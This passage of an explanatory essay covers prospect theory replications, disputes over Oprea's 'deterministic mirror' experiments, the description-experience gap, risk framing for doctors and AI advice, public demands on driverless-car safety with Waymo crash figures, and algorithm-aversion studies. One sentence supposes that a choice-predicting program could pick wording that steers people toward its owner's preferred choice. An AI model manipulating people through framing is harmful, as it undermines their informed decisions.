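| 10% chance of winning $25 | $2.50 | $3.70 | Seeks it |
| 90% chance of winning $25 | $22.50 | $16.99 | Avoids it |
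| 10% chance of losing $25 | −$2.50 | −$3.34 | Avoids it |
| 90% chance of losing $25 | −$22.50 | −$18.71 | Seeks it |

The same person could therefore buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Loss aversion matters most in gambles that mix gains and losses. Given an even chance of winning or losing, she would risk losing $10 only if she could win at least about $27.

### Replication in 19 countries

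At most 141 people answered each question in the 1979 study. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri et al. (2020) put 17 of that study's 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, adjusting the sums to local incomes. Sixteen of the 17 questions replicated, as did 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions, including the Allais pair above. The one failure involved a choice that people were almost evenly split on.

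About three quarters of the effects were smaller than in 1979. The finding that people's preferences flip when gains become losses was the weakest, and held in only 73 percent of the tests in individual countries. All the money was imaginary, as in the original study, although the team cites other research in which real money made little difference.

On average, 47 percent of a person's pairs of answers fitted prospect theory but not expected utility, 44 percent fitted both, and 9 percent fitted neither. Prospect theory could not fit fewer pairs than expected utility, because any choices that fit expected utility also fit some version of prospect theory. The most common number of pairs per person that fitted only prospect theory was five out of 13, so the theory describes groups better than individuals.

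### The same pattern without risk

A replication can show that the patterns are real without explaining what causes them. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested whether the patterns depend on risk at all.

Participants saw a description of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 empty. In the lottery, they would get the contents of one box chosen at random. In its "deterministic mirror", they would get the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 for certain in this example. They valued each version by choosing between the boxes and a list of sure sums rising in $1 steps. A cautious person has good reason to value the lottery at less than $22.50, but valuing the mirror at less is a mistake.

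People made this mistake in the direction prospect theory predicts. Among the 184 participants in the main experiment, the fourfold pattern was about 97 percent as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. A version of loss aversion was about 80 percent as strong, even though reasonable answers to the mirror questions could never lead to a loss. Participants who showed the patterns strongly in one version tended to show them in the other (correlation 0.62). Only 14 percent behaved as a pure theory of risk preferences would predict, showing the patterns in lotteries but not in mirrors.

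Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from the difficulty of valuing a complicated object. He suspects that people use a rough rule to avoid the effort of setting up the problem properly. Hard arithmetic does not seem to be the reason, since using four boxes instead of 100 changed the results little. In another run, with university students and stakes five times as high, the fourfold pattern was weaker for both lotteries and mirrors, and the effect for mirrors was 82 percent as large as for lotteries.

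He also asked people to name a price instead of choosing from a list. This changed their valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did. Bohnet and Zeckhauser used a similar procedure to measure the minimum acceptable probability, so its exact level may also depend on how the experimenter asks.

### Confused participants or a general mistake?

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the data from *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* and attributed the results to a confusing experiment. Three quarters of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among those who made no errors, the median participant valued mirrors at or close to the correct amount and lotteries in line with prospect theory.

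Simonsohn reported on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, that 21 percent of participants in Oprea's experiments valued a 10 percent share or chance of $25 more highly than a 90 percent one, compared with about 3 percent in earlier studies. Among participants with no comprehension errors, 12.4 percent still did so. In a second critique, *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, Sohn (2025) puts the share who valued 90 boxes below 10 boxes at 55 percent. The two critiques differ widely on the scale of the confusion, but both find that random answers produce much of the pattern in the mirrors.

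Random answers can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts, because they average near the middle of the scale. Suppose seven out of eight people correctly value the mirror with 10 full boxes at $2.50, and the eighth picks a number between 0 and 25 at random. The average is then $3.75, almost exactly what prospect theory predicts for the lottery. For 90 full boxes, the same share of random answers pulls the average below the correct $22.50. People who answer carelessly about mirrors probably do so about lotteries too, which would help explain the correlation.

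Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, argues that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among participants with no comprehension errors, the average mirror valuation in every task still differed from the correct amount in the direction prospect theory predicts. About three quarters of their valuation errors went in that direction, and the correlation remained strong. He adds that the comprehension questions were meant to teach participants the rules, and that errors fell sharply as participants worked through them.

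This reply shows that the errors are lopsided, but random answers would also make them lopsided, and a careless minority can shift the average without moving the median. A choice between two options avoids this problem because random answers would split evenly. Experiments with such choices have produced conflicting results. Oprea cites a 2023 experiment by Vieider in which people treated lotteries and mirrors almost identically, while Data Colada describes one by George Wu that found large differences. This conflict casts doubt on the original claim that people treat the two nearly the same, though some people clearly do make these mistakes when there is no risk.

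Wakker, an economist who wrote a textbook on prospect theory, accepts the basic finding but thinks it supports the theory. In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) points out that Kahneman and Tversky never considered these patterns rational or limited them to risk. They based the theory partly on the fact that people notice changes in brightness or temperature more than absolute levels. Oprea, in a reply to Data Colada, says he is not rejecting prospect theory as a description.

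"Complexity" also needs a precise definition before it can predict much. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) adds a term to expected utility that depends on how different the possible outcomes seem to the person, so disliking complexity is part of disliking risk. *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026) shows that different definitions lead to different predictions, for example about which insurance deductible people will choose.

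An adviser needs to know whether a choice reflects what someone wants or a mistake in working it out. If a patient turns down a good treatment, her doctor should respect that if she dreads a rare side effect, but help her think it through if she has only misjudged how much a 1 percent risk should count. Oprea and Wakker agree that distorted weights are a poor guide to people's interests. Wakker also cites his earlier work using prospect theory to remove the distortion from people's stated preferences.

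Decision-support software could help settle the dispute. If the patterns arise because gambles are hard to value, many of them should disappear once a program shows each option's average result, but people who dislike the risk itself should keep avoiding it. Oprea says convincing evidence from simplifying lotteries would complement his own, but that it is hard to know in advance what makes a lottery easy to value.

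### Learning the odds from experience

In all these experiments, participants read the odds. People more often learn about risks by seeing what happens, and may then make the opposite choices. In a 2004 experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, some participants read the odds, while others pressed buttons to draw as many sample outcomes as they liked before choosing.

| Choice | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
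|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4, or 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of 32, or 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of losing 4, or a sure loss of 3 | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32, or a sure loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |

People who read the odds of a gamble gave the rare outcome more influence than people who learned the odds by sampling. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined data from many such experiments, with more than 6,000 participants and 70,000 choices. The gap between the two groups' choices averaged 9.7 percentage points. It was about 20 points when one option was safe and nearly vanished when both were risky.

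The main cause was that people stopped sampling too soon. They typically drew 20 times in total, or 14 when one option was safe, and in 36 percent of cases they missed at least one possible outcome. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10 percent outcome has a 48 percent chance of never seeing it. But Wulff and colleagues still found a gap among people whose samples matched the true odds, so missing information is only part of the explanation.

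Heilprin (2026), in *Explaining Variation in the Description-Experience Gap*, proposes that people choose by remembering a few past outcomes and asking which option did better. In the simplest case, they remember one outcome for each option. An 80 percent chance of 4 then beats a sure 3 four times out of five, so the account predicts that most people will gamble. A 20 percent chance of 4 beats a 25 percent chance of 3 only 20 percent of the time. The 25 percent chance of 3 also wins 20 percent of the time, when it pays and the other option does not (0.25 × 0.8). The account therefore predicts no clear preference, which fits the finding that the gap between choices from description and choices from experience shrinks when both options are risky. It correctly predicted the direction of the gap in two new experiments with 674 people and in data from 29 earlier studies.

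### Presenting a risk to the person who decides

Rewording advice can change people's decisions, though under expected utility it should not. In one version of a question that Ruggeri's team repeated, people imagine receiving 1,000 and then choose between another 500 for sure and an even chance of another 1,000. In the other, they imagine receiving 2,000 and choose between losing 500 for sure and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both versions offer a total of 1,500 for sure or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, but in all 19 countries people were more willing to gamble in the second.

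Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, from 1981, concerns a disease expected to kill 600 people. When people chose between a programme that would save 200 for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72 percent chose the certain option. When the same option was described as 400 people dying, only 22 percent chose it. Medical software that reports 90 percent survival may therefore lead to different decisions from software that reports 10 percent mortality. Showing both figures at least avoids choosing a reference point for the doctor, though she may still pay attention to only one.

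A doctor's experience also affects how much weight she gives a risk. Suppose a drug causes a serious reaction in 1 percent of patients. Under the 1992 estimates, a doctor who reads this figure treats it as if it were about 4 percent. Another doctor has given the drug to 50 patients and never looked up the risk. There is a 61 percent chance that none of them had a reaction, in which case she may ignore the risk entirely. A warning that states the true rate could help the second doctor but push the first further from the right decision.

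People also learn how reliable a program is in one of these two ways. If a program is wrong in 5 percent of cases and 20 doctors each check 20 of its answers, about seven of the doctors will see no errors and about five will see two or more. Some could then rely on the program far too much and others far too little, even though each drew a sensible conclusion from what she saw. Showing them the program's full record along with their own cases would correct for these chance differences, but they might then give the rare errors too much weight.

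### Machines that predict human choices

A robot working beside people has to predict what they will do. Many robots used what engineers call a noisily rational model, in which the probability that a person chooses an action is

exp(θ × R) / the sum of exp(θ × R) over all available actions.

R is the action's average reward, and θ measures how reliably the person picks the best action. If θ is 0, she chooses at random. However small θ is, the model never predicts that most people will choose the option with the lower average reward. For the choice between $100 and an 80 percent chance of $130, with θ at 0.1, it predicts that 60 percent will gamble. Kwon and colleagues replaced R with the prospect-theory value. With the 1992 parameters and the same θ, the model then predicts that 79 percent will take the sure $100.

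To compare the models, researchers asked 30 people online to imagine driving a rental car towards a yellow light. Stopping meant a fine for returning the car late, while accelerating meant a $500 ticket if the light turned red. Most people chose to stop, even when the light had only a 5 percent chance of turning red and accelerating was the better choice. The prospect-theory model predicted their decisions more accurately. That result alone is weak evidence, because the rational model is a special case of the prospect-theory model, which has five extra parameters and can always fit a given set of choices at least as well.

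In a second experiment, a robot arm had to act on its predictions while it stacked cups with a person. The version that used prospect theory predicted that people would choose the safer option and planned its movements to keep out of their way. People finished the task more efficiently with this version and preferred working with it.

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) describes a competition to predict people's choices in 270 problems, some with unknown odds or with feedback after each choice. One benchmark was BEAST ("best estimate and sampling tools"), which had done very well in an earlier competition. It assumes that people respond to average payoffs but also imagine a partly biased sample of outcomes, and it does not share the assumptions of either expected utility or prospect theory. All seven entries that combined machine learning with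 behavioural theory used BEAST's predictions as an input.

*Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) reports that hybrids of this kind have made the most accurate predictions on the largest datasets, and it extends the approach to gambles described in words. Data on people's choices between such gambles are scarce, so in one version the researchers first trained their models on 20,000 artificial problems with answers supplied by BEAST.

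The adviser may now be a language model, which can have its own way of handling risk. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tests 20 such models on gambles, giving them either the odds or past outcomes, and compares their choices with those of people and of an agent that maximises its average payoff. A hospital could run the same test on a model before letting it advise doctors.

A program that can predict how wording affects a choice could also pick the wording that leads people to the choice its owner wants. One safeguard would be to decide how the program will describe risks before anyone knows what it will recommend.

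## Driverless cars: how safe is safe enough

A person who gets into a driverless taxi takes a risk he cannot easily check. If he only wants to lower his chance of dying, under the rational-actor model he should accept the car once it is even slightly safer than the driver it replaces. Suppose his lifetime chance of dying in a crash is 1 in 600. A car with 10 percent fewer fatal crashes lowers it to 1 in 667, so he should switch. Giving too much weight to small probabilities, as people do in prospect theory, does not change this, because it inflates both risks and the car's is still smaller.

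The rule depends on who would otherwise be driving. For someone who would take a taxi, that is the taxi driver. Someone who would drive himself, sober and carefully, may already be safer than average, so a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver could raise his risk.

### How much safety people ask for

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China about the traffic risks they would accept. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, added 549 people in South Korea. Participants rated how acceptable they found a series of death rates, from 1 person in 1,000 a year to 1 in 10 million. Some rated them for ordinary traffic, and others for a future in which cars drive themselves. The researchers calculated how many times safer self-driving cars would have to be, instead of asking participants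 directly. They worked out the death rate that a given share of each group would accept, then divided one group's rate by the other's.

Half of the South Korean respondents would accept about 10 deaths per million people a year from human drivers, but only 2.2 from driverless cars. Averaged over different levels of acceptance, the acceptable death rate for human drivers was 5.5 times that for driverless cars in South Korea and 4.7 times in China. Liu and colleagues summarise this as a demand that driverless cars be four to five times as safe as human drivers, which means 75 to 80 percent fewer deaths. The ratios for injuries were lower, at 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China.

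People's answers about absolute risk are hard to take literally. South Korea's actual death rate was about eight times what half of the Korean respondents said they would accept from human drivers, and China's was about 90 times what half of the Chinese respondents would accept, yet people in both countries travel by road. The ratio between the risk people accept from driverless cars and from human drivers is more trustworthy, because trouble with very small numbers should affect answers about both.

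A simpler experiment had a similar result. Korean students imagined a taxi ride and rated their willingness to take it from 1 to 10. When the taxi had average safety, they rated it 6.1 with a human driver and 4.6 without one. Another group read that the driverless taxi was five times as safe as the average driver and rated it 5.6, which was not significantly lower than the rating for the human-driven taxi. The driverless taxi still caused more fear than the human-driven one (5.4 compared with 3.5).

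Students who read that the two taxis were equally safe also trusted the machine's driving less, so some may not have believed the claim. Doubt of this kind can justify a high demand. Suppose a passenger hears that a car is n times as safe as a human driver, but thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the claim is wrong and the car is really three times as dangerous. She should ride only if

0.75 × (1/n) + 0.25 × 3 < 1,

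which means that n must be above 3. If she puts the chance at 2 in 7, n must be above 5. Someone who cares only about staying alive could therefore make the same demand as Liu's participants, provided she doubts the figures enough.

### Thinking oneself a better driver

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) surveyed 4,566 Americans in three studies about how safe driverless cars need to be. In the first, only 11 percent said they would ride in a driverless car that was 10 percent safer than the average driver. The median respondent also thought that 66 percent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove the way he or she did.

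In the second survey, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76 percent of US drivers. Only half of drivers can be safer than the median driver, so many of them were wrong. People who rated their own driving as safer also wanted the car to be safer, and in the first survey this self-rating predicted the level of safety they wanted better than age or gender did. But people gave both answers on a scale from 0 to 100, so anyone who tends to choose high numbers would seem both to think highly of their own driving and to want a safer car.

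In the third survey, an experiment, half of the 1,925 participants first read that most people overrate themselves, with driving as one of the examples. They then placed their own driving at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the others. They also demanded less of a human driver, but their demands on driverless cars did not fall significantly. Those demands should have fallen too if people wanted very safe cars mainly because they thought they drove so well.

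Overall, participants in the third survey wanted a driverless car to be safer than 79 percent of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68 percent. Most of the demand for safety therefore applies to human drivers too. Shariff and colleagues attribute the 11-point difference to algorithm aversion. A few people were more lenient towards driverless cars. In the second survey, 19 respondents would have ridden in a driverless car that ranked among the very worst drivers in the country, but only one respondent would have accepted a human driver that bad.

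### Dread, novelty and feeling

Research on other hazards had already suggested that people would make such demands. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the risks society tolerates with the benefits it gets in return. He estimated that people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from equally beneficial ones that others impose on them. His method assumes that society has already struck a good balance between risk and benefit. On that assumption, a driverless car is acceptable once it is at least as safe and useful as a human-driven one.

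Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues doubted the assumption and asked people for their views instead. In 1978 they published ratings of 30 activities and technologies by members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses. Participants judged how risky and how beneficial each was, as well as qualities such as how new it was and whether people exposed themselves to it by choice. This approach became known as the psychometric study of hazards.

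Slovic's 1987 article *Perception of Risk* described a larger study of 81 hazards, in which most of the hazards' qualities fell into two groups. The first, which he called "dread", covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal or unfairly distributed. The second covers hazards that are unfamiliar because they are new, invisible or poorly understood. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

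The same article compared how lay people and experts ranked the original 30 hazards, with 1 as the riskiest.

| | League of Women Voters | College students | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 7 |

The experts' ratings closely followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year. Lay people could also estimate annual deaths fairly well, and they gave nuclear power a low figure for an average year, but they ranked it first for risk because they were also thinking of a possible disaster. But there were only 15 experts, and a later review by Gene Rowe and George Wright, *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (2001), found little evidence that experts in general judge risks differently or more accurately.

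Slovic and others later argued that people often judge a risk by how they feel about its source, a shortcut they called the affect heuristic. In one of their experiments, people who read that nuclear power had large benefits rated it as less risky, although they had read nothing about its risks. Feeling can be a useful guide when someone has little time or information, but here it led people to draw a conclusion about risk from evidence about benefits.

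The psychometric research predicts that people will want a driverless car to be safer than a familiar car, because it is new and its passenger cannot control it. The role of feeling is less clear. In Liu's experiments with students, lower trust, but not fear, statistically accounted for the lower acceptance of the car's risks. Fear accounted for more of the unwillingness to ride. These are correlations, and some students may have reported more fear because they had already decided against the car.

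### The crash record

The largest published comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo's *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes involving a serious injury or death. Waymo's cars had about 3, which is 95 percent fewer and makes them roughly 19 times as safe. They also had 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury, about 180 compared with 1,020, which makes them between five and six times as safe. On injuries, Waymo already exceeds the multiple that Liu's participants wanted.

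These are the company's own figures, though it uses public crash reports and a method published in peer-reviewed journals. Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than for human-driven vehicles overall and 90 percent fewer than for the newest human-driven vehicles. Better vehicles therefore explain little of the difference. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports driverless crashes to the US regulator. It compares types of crash rather than rates, but its results are consistent with these findings.

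The comparison has several limits. It excludes freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive person would gain less than the average suggests. Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, but airbag deployments, which do not depend on passengers, also fell by 82 percent. Remote staff help the cars in unusual situations, so the figures are for cars with human support. Other companies' cars may be less safe.

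Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough. In the United States, a little over one person dies for every 100 million miles of driving, so about three people would have died over Waymo's distance at the national rate. Three is too few to show whether a car halves the risk. To detect a 10 percent improvement, researchers would need enough driving for roughly 400 expected deaths, which is more than 30 billion miles. Until the cars are in wide use, anyone applying the rule of accepting a slightly safer car therefore has to rely on injuries or simulations instead of deaths.

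### What the public believes

Few people seem to know about these results, or to believe them. In May 2026, YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) asked 1,112 US citizens whether it was safer to ride in a driverless car or one driven by an average person. Sixty-five percent chose the average person and 7 percent chose the driverless car. When the choice was between a driverless car and "a car driven by you", 72 percent chose themselves and 8 percent chose the driverless car. Overrating one's own driving can explain only a small part of this preference for human drivers, since most people also thought the average driver was safer.

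Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 adults, of whom 71 percent would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. Forty percent of those who had ridden in one would be very or extremely comfortable doing so, compared with 5 percent of those who had not. Experience may reduce fear, as the psychometric research suggests, but people who were never afraid are also more likely to have tried one.

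Living near driverless taxis is evidently not enough to make people trust them. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) describes a poll of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents in which most doubted the cars' safety, although Waymo has driven 67 million miles in the area. In London, a Greater London Authority poll in June 2026 found that 42 percent opposed driverless passenger vehicles and 29 percent supported them. The most common worry was how the vehicles would handle unexpected situations.

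Someone who refuses to ride in driverless cars because she thinks they are more dangerous than human-driven ones is acting consistently with expected utility theory. Her mistake is in her beliefs, which better information could correct. The students in Liu's study were still reluctant after being given the safety figures, so information alone may not be enough for them.

### What a death count leaves out

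Those who think the public is too afraid of driverless cars say that the fear leads to deaths. In 2017, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, compared allowing the cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. In their models, allowing them earlier saved hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years, and more than half a million in some cases.

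These estimates depend on how the cars improve. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2018. If every car had been driverless and 10 percent safer, 3,700 of them would have lived, or 111,000 over 30 years at the same rate. The larger estimates hold only if the cars become much safer while in use, and do so sooner than they would in testing. People must also be willing to ride in them, and only 11 percent of Shariff's respondents would ride in cars that were 10 percent safer.

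Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that people hold driverless cars to a stricter standard than human drivers. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic signals across a third of San Francisco, and some Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Nobody was hurt, but the incident made the news. Crashes involving human drivers kill about 115 Americans on an average day, and most of these crashes get little attention.

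Slovic answered this kind of argument by saying that lay people may lack information, but their idea of risk includes legitimate concerns that experts leave out. One is consent, since pedestrians, unlike passengers, cannot opt out of the risk from a driverless taxi. Total deaths could also fall while deaths rise among people who never agreed to the risk. Waymo's record is reassuring here, with 93 percent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians and 86 percent fewer that injure cyclists. In a 2023 talk, *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles*, the engineer Philip Koopman named the governance of deployment as the main ethical issue, meaning who decides that a car is safe enough and on what data. Good results do not settle that question, particularly if the company that sells the rides also publishes the figures.

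A court can punish a drunk driver who kills someone, but blame may be harder to assign when the car drives itself. In the YouGov survey, 40 percent of people listed confusion about liability as a disadvantage of driverless taxis. People may also feel betrayed by a car that was supposed to be safer, much like the people who avoided the riskier airbag in Koehler and Gershoff's study. In another of their experiments, participants awarded higher punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. Shariff and colleagues cite this result and suggest that companies that promise near-perfect safety could make the public angrier about each crash.

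Human drivers make mistakes separately, but thousands of driverless cars may run the same software. One crash can therefore be evidence about the whole fleet, so it is reasonable to pay it more attention than a crash caused by one tired driver. A faulty update could also harm many people at once, and a good record so far cannot rule that out. A death count can include this risk if someone estimates its probability. Suppose driverless cars save 5,000 lives a year but carry a 1 percent annual chance of a failure that kills 10,000 people. Such failures would kill an average of 100 people a year, so the cars would still save 4,900 lives. Anyone who opposes the cars because of this risk must think that deaths in a single disaster matter much more than the same number spread over time.

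Some findings would count as errors on either view. Concerns about consent or blame do not make it true that the average driver is safer than a Waymo car in San Francisco, where Waymo's rate of injury crashes is a tenth of the human benchmark. Nor can they justify most drivers' belief that they are in the top quarter, or a lower estimate of a technology's risk after reading only about its benefits. (The YouGov question asked about driverless cars in general, so some of the 65 percent may have had worse cars in mind.)

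People who object to driverless cars because they lack control should also be wary of taxis with human drivers. Yet in a YouGov poll of 1,000 British adults, 85 percent would choose the human driver if price and convenience were the same. Some people may value being able to talk to the driver. Researchers could test this by offering a driverless taxi with a stop button or a person to speak to over a phone line. If acceptance did not rise, lack of control would probably not be the reason for the objection.

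Supporters of early deployment can also be wrong by their own standard, the number of deaths. Shariff and colleagues criticise the common promise that driverless cars will prevent 94 percent of road deaths. The figure comes from the share of crashes blamed on human error. The promise holds only if the cars would avoid all of these crashes and cause no new ones. Liu and colleagues warn that cars only slightly safer than people would still have many crashes, which could turn the public against them for years. If that happened, allowing the cars early would lead to more deaths than waiting.

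### Keeping a person at the wheel or on call

Many people would be happier with a human in charge. The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that US drivers increasingly prefer systems that steer and control speed while the driver keeps watch, and see them as safer than before. Over the same period, they became less comfortable with driverless taxis. A rule that someone must stay at the wheel would satisfy the wish for control and provide a person to blame, but it would not necessarily prevent crashes.

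Waymo's cars are involved in an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles, which is more than a century of driving for someone who drives 13,000 miles a year. A person supervising such a car would have almost nothing to do but would still have to stay alert. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. The safer the car, the fewer crashes a supervisor can prevent, and the more likely it is that mistaken interventions will cause more harm than correct ones avert.

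One remote worker can look after many cars only if the cars need help at different times. If each car makes one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, one person can handle at most 120 cars. If a power cut makes each car send a request every five minutes, that person can handle only 10. During the San Francisco outage, Waymo's cars sent requests faster than its staff could answer them. A regulator who requires a person on call should therefore ask how many cars that person covers on the worst day, and what the cars do while they wait.

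## Forecasters choosing between their own judgement and an algorithm's

A forecaster who earns more for being accurate, and who cares only about the money, should use whichever method makes the smaller errors. For many kinds of prediction, that method has long been a statistical formula, yet many professionals have relied on their own judgement instead. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a review of 136 studies in which formulas predicted people's health and behaviour about 10 percent more accurately on average than human forecasters did.

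### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that people abandon formulas after seeing them make mistakes. In their first experiment, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They read facts about real former students, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how each had ranked among classmates on a mix of grades, reputation and later success at work. A statistical model forecast the same rankings from the same facts.

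In the first stage, one group made 15 forecasts and saw how far off each was. Another group saw the model's forecasts and errors, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then had 10 more students to forecast and would earn a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. Before starting, they chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would count for all 10.

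The model's forecasts were off by 22 percentiles on average and the participants' by 27, so choosing the model was worth $1.78 and choosing oneself $1.38. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to choose the model than people who had not, even if they had seen that its forecasts were better than their own. People who had seen only their own errors, which were larger, were not significantly less likely to choose themselves. The results were similar when people chose between the model and another person. They were also similar when people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, though their errors in that task were about twice the model's. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion. The term now covers any preference for human judgement over an algorithm that is at least as good.

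It was reasonable for people to lose some confidence in the model, because they had expected too much of it. The table gives the share of forecasts that each group in the first experiment thought would fall within 5 percentiles of the truth. The actual shares can be calculated from the bonuses.

| | Saw neither | Saw own forecasts | Saw the model's | Saw both | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's forecasts | 47% | 48% | 28% | 37% | 18% |
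| Own forecasts | 37% | 27% | 33% | 32% | 14% |

People who had seen the model forecast judged its accuracy better than those who had not, but they still expected their own forecasts to succeed more than twice as often as they actually did. The group that had seen both the model's and the human forecasts expected the model to earn about 50 cents more over ten forecasts. Beliefs about accuracy therefore do not easily explain why, across the experiments, people who had seen the model usually chose the human forecasts. Most people who were equally confident in both also chose the human forecasts. They may have disliked using the model, or the five-point confidence scale may have been too coarse to capture small differences in their confidence.

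Participants in every group thought the model was more likely than a person to make a perfect forecast, contrary to an older explanation that people hope for a perfect forecast and think only a human can make one. They did think people were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, but this was a poor reason to choose themselves, since nobody received feedback during the ten paid forecasts.

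### Being able to adjust the forecast

The same researchers tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). They asked 288 people to forecast high-school students' percentiles on a maths test, and told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, only 32 percent chose to use it. The share rose to 76 percent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73 percent when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. People who could change the forecasts also earned more, because more of them used the model.

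A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how much participants could adjust the model's forecasts. Forty-seven percent chose the model when they could not adjust its forecasts, compared with 71 percent when they could move each one by up to 10 percentiles, 71 percent with a limit of 5, and 68 percent with a limit of 2.

A concern for accuracy does not easily explain this. Moving each forecast by at most 2 percentiles cannot reduce the average error by more than 2 percentiles. Someone who cares only about accuracy, and who rejects the fixed model but accepts the adjustable one, must therefore think her own forecasts are better than the model's, but by no more than 2 percentiles. Some participants may have been that close to indifferent between the two, especially as 2 percentiles were worth only about 4 cents. But the share who used the model rose by 21 percentage points, which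 suggests that many people value having some say for its own sake. Participants who could adjust the forecasts by up to 2 percentiles moved them by only 1.3 on average.

In a third experiment, people who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process, and more likely to choose the model again after learning how they had done. Limiting adjustments to 2 percentiles also means they can add at most 2 percentiles to the average error. Small adjustments are harder to allow when a program gives yes-or-no answers, such as whether a patient has a fracture. A doctor can only accept or overrule such an answer, and overruling a correct one is a much larger mistake than shifting a forecast slightly.

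### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often favour algorithms. In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, but some people read that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm simply averaged 415 earlier guesses. The researchers measured

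weight on advice = (second guess − first guess)/(advice − first guess),

which is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. The average was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for other people. Someone whose first guess was 143 pounds would then move to 152 on the algorithm's advice and to 149 on other people's.

Logg and colleagues found the same preference for algorithmic advice when people forecast the popularity of songs, and even when they predicted whether one person would find another attractive. Other researchers, asked to guess the result of the attraction experiment, predicted the opposite. Although people in the weight-guessing experiment relied more on advice they thought came from an algorithm than on advice they thought came from humans, they still relied on it too little. One other person's guess should count about as much as one's own, but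 this advice was the average of 415 guesses and should have counted far more. It was off by only a pound.

The two sets of experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and most of Dietvorst's participants who had no information about the model's performance also chose the model. The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who made forecasts regularly gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

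These experiments used simple formulas and averages and are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers have since compared people's reactions to humans and machines in many other settings. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 163 studies covering 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personal treatment. When both conditions held, people preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations; otherwise, they preferred humans by an average of 0.50. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a human 58 percent of the time in the first case and 36 percent in the second.

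The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* breaks the results down further. The table leaves out eight extreme results. Positive numbers mean people preferred AI.

| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
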